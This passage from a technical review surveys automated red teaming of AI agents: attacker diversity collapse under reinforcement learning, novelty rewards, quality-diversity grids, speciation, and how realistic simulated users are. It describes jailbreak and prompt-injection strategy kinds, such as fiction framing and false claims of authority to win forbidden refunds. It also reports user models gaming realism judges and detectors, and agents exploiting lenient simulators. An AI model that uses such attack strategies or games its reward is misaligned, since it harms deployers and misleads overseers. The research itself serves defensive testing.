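Here d_b(u) is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacker's attempts at request b after u updates, and the sums run over a set of test requests. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Tava used eight attempts at each of 26 requests held out of training. The table gives the results after 24 updates.

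| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR among attempts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attempts that succeed, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Share of successes that use the most common kind of attack | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The success rates were measured against the untrained defender, so they reflect only the attacker's improvement. The attacker therefore got much better at its task while losing well over a third of its spread. A shorter experiment could have missed this loss, because in two runs the spread first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value. ADR fell below 0.75 only after ten to twelve updates.

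Some of the decline comes from attempts growing longer during training, since longer attempts tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. The second row adjusts for length and shows a smaller decline, with intervals that stay below 1 but extend above 0.75. It is therefore fairly clear that the attacker's attempts became less varied, but less clear by how much. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which makes the intervals too optimistic.

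The last row shows that ADR does not measure how many strategies the attacks use. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven kinds. In Run 1, 79% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. By the end of Run 3, four kinds each made up between 17% and 32% of the successes, yet ADR was the same as in Run 1. Attacks of the same kind can also become more similar. In one run, the average distance between attacks of the same kind fell from 0.208 to 0.130 while the mix of kinds became more even.

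### Six possible causes

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by running three versions of the training. One repeated the original method, one froze the defender, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 | Attempts that succeed after 12 | Attempts that succeed after 24 |
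|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Both sides train, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker's attempts lost variety sooner when the defender was frozen, but they ended up about as varied as they did otherwise. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red, whose attacks stayed more varied when it faced many defenders. Halving the learning rate seems to preserve diversity mainly by slowing the attacker's learning. When 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, ADR averaged 0.75 at the halved rate and 0.93 at the full rate.

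Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to resist most attacks, which leaves only a few that work | Narrowing came sooner with a frozen defender | Not needed for narrowing; training the defender delayed it by about six updates |
| Some attacks work better than others from the start | In every version, attempts that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often | Present throughout, but its source is unknown |
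| The reward reinforces whatever has just worked | Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general in all 72 updates of the first study | Fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attempts, which may be a skewed sample | The chosen attempts were as varied as the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-speed attacker had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread | Ruled out as the main cause |
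| ADR measures something other than diversity | Allowing for length raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The most likely explanation combines the second and third rows. Some attacks have an advantage to begin with, and the reward enlarges it, as in the refund example. By the end of the version in which both sides trained, between 83% and 88% of the attacker's attempts opened with the same four words. These attempts succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. For several updates before that, the attempts with other openings had a negative average advantage, so training discouraged them even though they worked about half the time.

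The study's main weakness is that each version ran only once, from a single random seed. The first two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, but their ADRs were 0.16 apart by then. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap after 12 updates. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the four runs in which both sides trained at full speed, including those from the earlier study, had ADRs between 0.70 and 0.89 at that point.

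The evidence for the reward's role is also indirect, since Tava did not try a different reward. If success drives the narrowing, a kind of attack that is overrepresented among the successes should become more common in the next batch. In the three earlier runs, the link between the two was close to zero. Each defender update was also small, at about 12 training steps, so a defender that learned faster might have had a larger effect.

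### Different wording, same strategy

Remedies for diversity collapse depend on what counts as a difference. For example, three user models might all try to get the airline's agent to grant a forbidden refund. One claims to work for the airline, another claims to be a travel agent with special permission, and the third describes a family emergency. The first two may share almost no words, while the first and third may name the same flight, fare and booking, so a measure based on wording would group the first with the third. But if the developers teach the agent to check claims of permission, only the first two will stop working.

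This kind of repetition can be hard to notice in a large league. Suppose a league has 200 frozen user models, and 199 of them claim permission under different job titles. The agent handles these correctly 80% of the time. The last user model appeals to emotion, and the agent handles it correctly only 40% of the time. Under f_hard with p = 2, each of the 199 has a weight of 0.04 and the last has a weight of 0.36, so the agent meets the last one in only 4% of conversations. If the league kept just one of the 199, that share would be 90%. The other 198 add nothing new and leave fewer conversations for the more serious weakness.

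The most direct test of whether two user models differ is to train the agent against one and see whether the other still succeeds. Attacks that look alike to people can differ by this test. The ring attacks on the Go program KataGo look like a single idea to a human player, but after learning to handle some of them, the program was still vulnerable to others.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test for prompt injection, comparing two earlier systems that train attackers by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both have measures to keep attacks varied. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding differences in wording or embeddings, but reported that the attacker could satisfy this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith uses an entropy bonus, which Bullwinkel and colleagues based theirs on.

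PISmith's attacker succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33%. He et al. then trained copies of a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on the successful attacks from each system and tested the trained agents against three new kinds of attack. The strongest of these succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks after training on PISmith's attacks, but on only 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks also produced the less robust agent in two of three other comparisons. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and those other differences were one or two tasks each. The experiment shows that an attacker with more successes can be worse to train against, but not that this is usual.

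### Rewards for novelty

A novelty reward gives the user model a higher score for attempts that differ from earlier ones. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia tried a simple form in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker to pursue any goal described in plain language. Before training, they collected a set of the attacker's attacks. During training, they gave it extra reward when the embedding of a new attack was far from those in the set.

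In one setting, adding the novelty reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on goals the attacker had not trained on. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had given the best results without the novelty reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each setting once and always gave the two rewards equal weight, so a smaller novelty reward might have avoided the collapse.

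The collected attacks never change, so an attacker could also exploit this reward by finding one approach that is far from all of them and repeating it indefinitely. Comparing each attempt with the attacker's own recent attempts would prevent this, but the attacker might then alternate between two old approaches.

PIPETTE deals with both problems by keeping a growing record of strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies, which it rebuilds at intervals without discarding the old entries. For each new attack, a language model then grades how fully the dictionary explains it. On top of the ordinary reward for success, the attacker earns

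S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and E runs from 0 for an unexplained attack to 1 for a fully explained one. A reworded version of an old strategy has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. Multiplying by S means that nonsense earns nothing either, however novel it is.

He and colleagues measured variety by how well each system's dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 with one model and 0.35 with another, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This comparison favours PIPETTE because its reward uses the same score. Agents trained with the full method resisted at least 90% of attacks that adapted to them and stayed nearly as useful as before. But PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so these results can't be attributed to the varied attacks alone.

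The weak point is the language model used to identify strategies. If it labels a superficial change as a new strategy, the attacker will learn to make superficial changes. Developers would need to check a sample of the supposedly new strategies by hand, as they do with the judge's verdicts.

### Archives with a place for each kind of attack

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions that differ in specified ways. It usually stores them in a grid and keeps only the best solution found for each cell. For the airline's agent, the rows could be the rules a user might try to break and the columns the ways of applying pressure. A new user model that claimed authority in order to get a refund would have to outperform the one already in that cell, so the grid could not fill up with 199 user models that all did this.

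Rainbow Teaming applied this idea to individual prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, describe it as an evolutionary process that alters existing prompts and keeps the best results. Their system, QDRT, trains several attackers, each specialised in part of a grid. The rows are 14 categories of harm, such as hate or defamation, and the columns are styles of attack, such as role play or slang. QDRT gives an attacker a target cell, rewards it for producing an attack that fits that cell, and uses the stored attacks as further training data.

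Wang and colleagues report that QDRT covered 28% more of the grid than the best earlier methods. One of those methods samples prompts in proportion to their reward instead of seeking only the highest reward. In the earlier example, that would keep the two approaches at 60% and 40% of attempts indefinitely. But unlike a grid with empty cells, it doesn't encourage the attacker to look for approaches it has never tried.

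A grid can only encourage the differences that its designers thought of. If the columns describe single messages, a user model that wears the agent down over twenty turns has no cell of its own and might be replaced by a more successful attack of a different kind. Coverage is also easy to misread, because a cell counts as filled even if its best attack seldom works. In a league, an archive would be most useful for deciding which frozen user models to keep.

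### Grouping similar attacks into species

Speciation, a technique from evolutionary computing, doesn't need a predefined grid. It groups similar candidates into species as the search goes on and mostly breeds new candidates within a species, so a promising but still weak candidate doesn't have to compete with the whole population at once.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested how much the results depend on the definition of a species. They compared measuring similarity by the distance between embeddings with asking a language model whether each prompt logically implied the other. They also compared leader-based and density-based grouping. Leader-based grouping puts a prompt in a species if the prompt is close enough to the species' best member. Density-based grouping can put two prompts in the same species because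 a chain of similar prompts connects them.

Each search began with the same 50 prompts and tried 2,000. A moderation model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| Similarity | Grouping | Number of species | Average score of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
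| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The best 50 prompts became less varied in every version as the search went on. Versions with more species did not reliably have higher scores or more varied top prompts, and the version with two species tied for the highest score. The differences in score between the two ways of grouping could be due to chance.

The similarity measure had a clearer effect. When density-based grouping used embeddings, the 21 highest-scoring species covered 20 of the original topics. When it used implication, nearly every grouped prompt fell into one huge species, because chains had joined prompts on unrelated subjects. Seventy of the top prompts had no species, and 34 of those descended from a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell therefore recommend reporting scores, species, variety and topics separately, which would be sensible for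 a league too.

### Separate goals for separate user models

Developers can also assign the attacker different approaches from the start. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker received a prompt that combined a general goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way of disguising the request. Another language model wrote the examples and disguises, which gave 36,220 combinations for training. In the best run, the attacker's success rate on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%, while its successful attacks became only slightly less varied. Trained attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, the opposite of the pattern in Tava's runs.

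The suggested disguises may explain the difference. Tava left strategies out of the prompt so that the attacker could choose its own, and the attacker used much the same one for every request. The average distance between its attempts at different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136. Giving user models different goals is therefore not enough to keep them diverse if they share weights and can choose the same approach. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, and neither compared training with and without assigned strategies. Tencent's ROA-Star made that comparison in StarCraft, where exploiters with assigned strategies produced a more robust main agent.

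Assigned strategies can be no more inventive than the person or model that writes them, and a user model may ignore them if another approach earns more reward. Goals can also change when they are turned into prompts. For some of the new goals, the generated prompts had drifted so far from the original goal that even successful attacks no longer produced the behavior being tested for, so the measured success rate was zero.

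### Periodic resets

AlphaStar's league reset each main exploiter to the human-imitation policy after saving a copy of it. Resetting a user model this way would immediately restore its original range of approaches, but the reward would be unchanged, so training might favor the same approach again.

There is little direct evidence on resets in dialogue, but Tava's first three runs give some idea of what to expect, since each started from the same untrained models. The runs ended with quite different mixes of attacks, but in all three the most common kind of successful attack was presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical. Resets would thus have added some variety, but the same kind of attack would still have been the most common.

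A reset should work better once the agent has learned to resist the last attack the user model found, because that attack then yields less reward, which pushes the new search toward different attacks.

The other difficulty is choosing when to reset the attackers. Tava's attackers kept most of their original variety through eight updates, but in one run only 4% of their first attempts succeeded by then. Resetting that early would fill the league with user models too weak to teach the agent much. *TStarBot-X*'s exploiters had this problem when their training periods were too short. Waiting until the attackers were strong would mean saving copies that had already lost variety, so the league's variety would have to come from differences between runs.

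## Checking that the failures found matter to real users

A league of varied user models is of little use if no real user would behave as they do. An agent that trains with them learns to handle problems that real users never cause, and may stay bad at handling the ones they do cause. Developers therefore need to know how simulated users differ from real ones, and whether an agent that improves in simulation also improves with real users.

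### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played the customers in its 165 airline and retail tasks. The team then gave the same tasks to 31 user models. The people and the models all talked to the same GPT-5.2 agent. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, an older model. The rates are approximate because the team identified most of these behaviours from word lists and text patterns.

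| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People typically began by saying they needed help with a return, but simulated customers often gave a full name, email address, order number and date in one message, so the agent did not have to work with incomplete information. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers politely suggested another way to proceed.

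This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose user models, up to 77.8% with the easiest. Four models that other researchers had built specially to imitate users made its job harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task, not to greater realism. A user model that makes an agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more like a person.

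Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap. *MIMESIS* reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% for a GPT-5.5 agent when three frontier models play the user, compared with 63.6% with people. But 63.6% is also the figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If it is the same measurement, part of the difference may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work either. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5 mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

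Simulated and real users also produce different failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, while the user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. A league of ordinary simulated users would therefore tend to find mistakes the agent makes in carrying out clear requests, and to miss misunderstandings that a better agent might have prevented by asking a question.

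An agent can complete some tasks with real people that it repeatedly fails in simulation. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with participants in the United States. Some of this difference is expected, because tasks selected for extreme results usually produce less extreme ones when repeated, whoever the user is.

### How an agent learns to please its simulated user

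Training makes these differences more harmful because the agent adapts to them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) that prompted user models often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one too early. An agent can benefit from these habits in training and then do worse with users who don't have them.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to edit documents and solve maths problems in conversation. The editing score, out of 100, measures how closely the final text matches a reference version.

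| Training | Editing score | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed, saved conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Live conversations with a prompted user model | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Live conversations with a calibrated user model | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user model made the agent worse at editing than no training. Calibrating the user model, by fine-tuning it on example conversations, reversed the damage. In maths, the difference between the last two rows is within the variation between runs.

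The paper presents calibration as a way to match human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a much larger language model that played the user and could see the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows the value of a stricter simulated user but provides little evidence about the value of a more human one.

The paper also derives a limit on how misleading a simulation can be. Let δₜ be the distance between the real user's and the user model's probabilities for the next message at turn t, on a scale from 0 to 2. If a conversation lasts H turns and no turn's reward is larger than R in size, the agent's expected total reward with real users differs from its total in simulation by at most

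R × Σ (H − t)δₜ, with t running from 0 to H − 1.

If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δH(H + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the limit. Early differences count for more because they affect everything that follows. The formula gives a worst case and is often loose. For 20 turns, any result falls within the limit once δ exceeds about 0.19.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same method and judges, changing only the user model. One user model was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side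 by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

The score of the assistant trained with the role-playing model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same model. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

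Giving the role-playing model different personas made up part of the difference on a separate benchmark. Using a larger fine-tuned model produced a better assistant, but using a larger role-playing model had no significant effect. These experiments simulated ordinary users and used a small assistant. The benefit might be smaller where answers are either right or wrong, since the choice of user model made no significant difference to results on the benchmark's maths and coding questions.

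### PPol and the range of human behaviour

A single realistic user model may still behave like only one kind of person. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) introduces Persona Policies (PPol), a method meant to reproduce the whole range of users. PPol adds instructions about how to communicate to the user model's prompt, without changing the model's weights or the task. One persona might be a distracted commuter who answers only one question at a time.

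A computer program writes these personas, and a language model improves the program over many rounds by editing its code. After each edit, the personas hold conversations with an agent. PPol reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as message length and how often the user pushes back, and compares them with the same numbers from real conversations. A classifier estimates how human each conversation looks. A second score, coverage, is

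1 − (a + b)/(2d), or 0 if that is negative.

Here a is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between real conversations. A large a means the personas leave out some kinds of people, and a large b means some personas don't resemble any real person. Ten copies of a typical customer would give a small b but a large a.

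On τ²-bench's retail tasks, PPol raised the classifier's average estimate from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. The figures for real people were 0.95 and 0.61. In a blind test with 87 conversations, annotators judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% of the time, and the ordinary simulated user 46.5% of the time.

The researchers then trained one agent on conversations with the ordinary simulated user and another on a mixture that included PPol's users. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the first 29.5%. The gain is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 23%. If each agent had about half of the chats, a simple 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −5 to 19 points. A comparison within tasks gave a stronger result, in which the second agent had about twice the first's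 odds of success. Unwanted actions occurred in 10.2% of the second agent's chats, compared with 18.6% of the first's.

PPol can only be as representative as its human data. For the retail and airline tasks, that data consisted of conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, in which paid participants, mostly English-speaking Americans, played customers. Real customers, such as someone who has lost a booking, may behave differently.

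### User models trained on human conversations

*MIMESIS* describes a user model with the same name, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Its developers at Meta trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to predict what the user would write next in real conversations with assistants.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, from a dataset in which people had explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies.
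3. It practised many simulation tasks by reinforcement learning, including 13 difficult behaviours found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway or not answering a clarifying question. A behaviour earned more reward if it came at a natural point and fitted the facts of the case.

The team then froze the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS and used it as the simulated user to train agents on a range of interactive tasks. They trained other agents by the same method with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both groups in eight environments with nine user models that neither group had trained with. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. The gain ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using the simulated user's private thoughts to coach the agent during training raised the average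 to 31.09.

All nine test users were models, so the experiment shows that the agents became less dependent on one simulated user, but not that they would serve people better. Suh and colleagues give some reason to expect that they would, because fine-tuning a user model on human conversations improved results with people in their study.

Imitating recorded messages has a drawback, because a person could have said many other things at the same point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead rewarded a user model for being hard to tell from the real person. A judge sees the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and gives a score s from 1 to 7 for how likely the generated reply is to be the real one. The reward is

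(min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A score of 4, which means the judge cannot tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The team added this cap because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the actual human did.

In one test, 360 people picked the generated reply over the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% of the time for Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% may mean that the model still exaggerated whatever people take as a sign that the writer is human. The study tested only individual replies and did not train an agent with the resulting user model. A user model could also pass this test every time without ever imitating the unusual users who cause the most trouble.

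A user model can exploit any reward for realism. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), user models trained against a small language-model judge wrote very long replies, asked needless questions and offered several alternative replies in brackets. Blocking some of these tricks led to others. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that a user model beat a fixed detector within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

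The team therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on a mix of new and old simulated conversations, much as a league keeps old opponents. A conversation counted as valid if it ended properly, expressed at least 80% of the user's goal and fooled at least one of three detectors, which is a fairly lenient test. The finished model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier model.

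None of these user models was trained with a reward for making an agent fail. They would be good starting points for a league, as the human-imitation policy was for AlphaStar's exploiters, but adversarial training might then make them less realistic.

### Realism or rarity

A league can keep its user models realistic by penalising unlikely behaviour, but this also removes models of strange users who do exist. Without the penalty, the league may fill up with failures that no real user will encounter.

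In this invented example, one kind of behaviour occurs in 10% of conversations and makes the agent fail 5% of the time. Another occurs in 0.01% and makes it fail 90% of the time. In a million conversations, the common behaviour causes 5,000 failures and the rare one causes 90. A KL penalty balances each behaviour's original frequency against its success rate, using the formula given earlier. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the user model uses the rare behaviour about five times as often as the common one. With β = 0.5, it uses the common one about 180 times as often as the rare one. The choice of β therefore largely determines which failure the developers will see.

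Common behaviour matters more for everyday reliability, so there is a good case for a strong penalty, but it has to measure distance from how real people write. If the user model starts as a prompted assistant, a KL penalty keeps it close to an assistant's polite, complete messages and discourages the short, irritable ones that real customers write. Starting from a model trained on human conversations avoids much of this problem. *ASTPrompter* (2024) searched for harmful prompts that were both fluent and likely to occur, but it measured likelihood with the model under attack, which doesn't show how often people write such prompts.

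Security is different because an attacker chooses what to do. How often an attack appeared in past conversations is a poor guide to how often it will appear in future, since one person can discover it and thousands can copy it. A likelihood penalty would hide the very attacks that developers need to find. It makes more sense to limit the search to what an attacker could do with the access, time and number of attempts that the developers assume. Even unreadable text can be a valid attack if someone can paste it into the chat.

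Some rare users sincerely need the agent's help. A person describing a medical emergency in an unfamiliar dialect may be one user in a hundred thousand, and would probably score low on realism if the score is based on average users. Weighting failures by severity helps, but developers should also reserve places in the league for models of particular groups of users, and check those models against real conversations with people in those groups.

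Realism and attack success do not always conflict so sharply. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) added a realism term to an automated search for harmful prompts. The prompts became more coherent, and this version also found more successful attacks than any other method in the comparison, probably because its prompts were more varied. Where the two aims do conflict, developers can use separate groups of user models to test reliability and security. They should also report the results separately, because an average would not accurately describe either customers or attackers.

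### A procedure for judging a league

The following checks start with the cheapest test of the agent and end with whether the league was worth its cost.

1. Test the agent with user models it has never met. Some should come from human conversations and some should be new exploiters trained against the finished agent. This shows whether the agent has merely learned the habits of its training partners. In the study by Suh and colleagues, each assistant trained with a role-playing user came within a point of the best assistant when tested with its own training partner. All of them fell further behind with the other user models, and furthest with the fine-tuned ones. One stayed within about 1.2 points of the best with all three role-playing users but was six points behind with a fine-tuned one, so success with several similar user models is weak evidence. Even the fine-tuned model was too generous,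 as it gave one assistant a gain of 12 points over the untrained version when people noticed none.

2. Test the agent with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. If the agents keep the same order, the simulation was good enough for ranking them. A security test also needs people who are trying to cause failures, as in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers. Small studies can miss real differences. Detecting a rise in success from 29.5% to 36.4% with 80% reliability takes about 720 conversations per agent. Rare failures are harder still, since 300 conversations without one show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

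3. Count distinct failures instead of successful attempts. Two failures can count as one if the same repair removes both. This prevents a user model that repeats one trick 10,000 times from looking productive. The number found says little about how many remain, and it depends on how broad each repair is.

4. Have people review a random sample of the failures. They should decide whether the agent really failed, whether a person could have behaved that way and whether the result would matter. In the human study on τ-bench, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed as successful, and 33% of those it had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Reviewers also need the agent's records, because a customer may be satisfied until the wrong chair arrives. If reviewers confirm 70 of 100 sampled failures, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%.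 Only a second sample, of conversations that the judge passed, can show what the judge missed.

5. Repeat the earlier tests after every repair. The frozen user models show whether an old failure has returned, and harmless requests that look suspicious show whether the agent has become too cautious. A repair that passes both may still fail against a new version of the same approach, so developers should also train a new user model against the repaired agent.

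6. Compare the cost with that of human testing. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, puts the cost of one run of a 108-scenario test with simulated users at $0.17, and estimates that human evaluation would cost 6,272 times as much, or about $1,070. This is one developer's estimate for one product, and the system only prompts its simulated users, whereas a league also has to train them. The more useful figure is the cost of each distinct failure that reviewers confirm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a league costs $60,000 and finds 30 such failures, while human testers cost $30,000 and find 12. The league is cheaper per failure, at $2,000 against $2,500. But if only eight of the testers' 12 failures are among the league's 30, dropping the testers would leave four undiscovered, and the cost per failure does not show how serious those four are.
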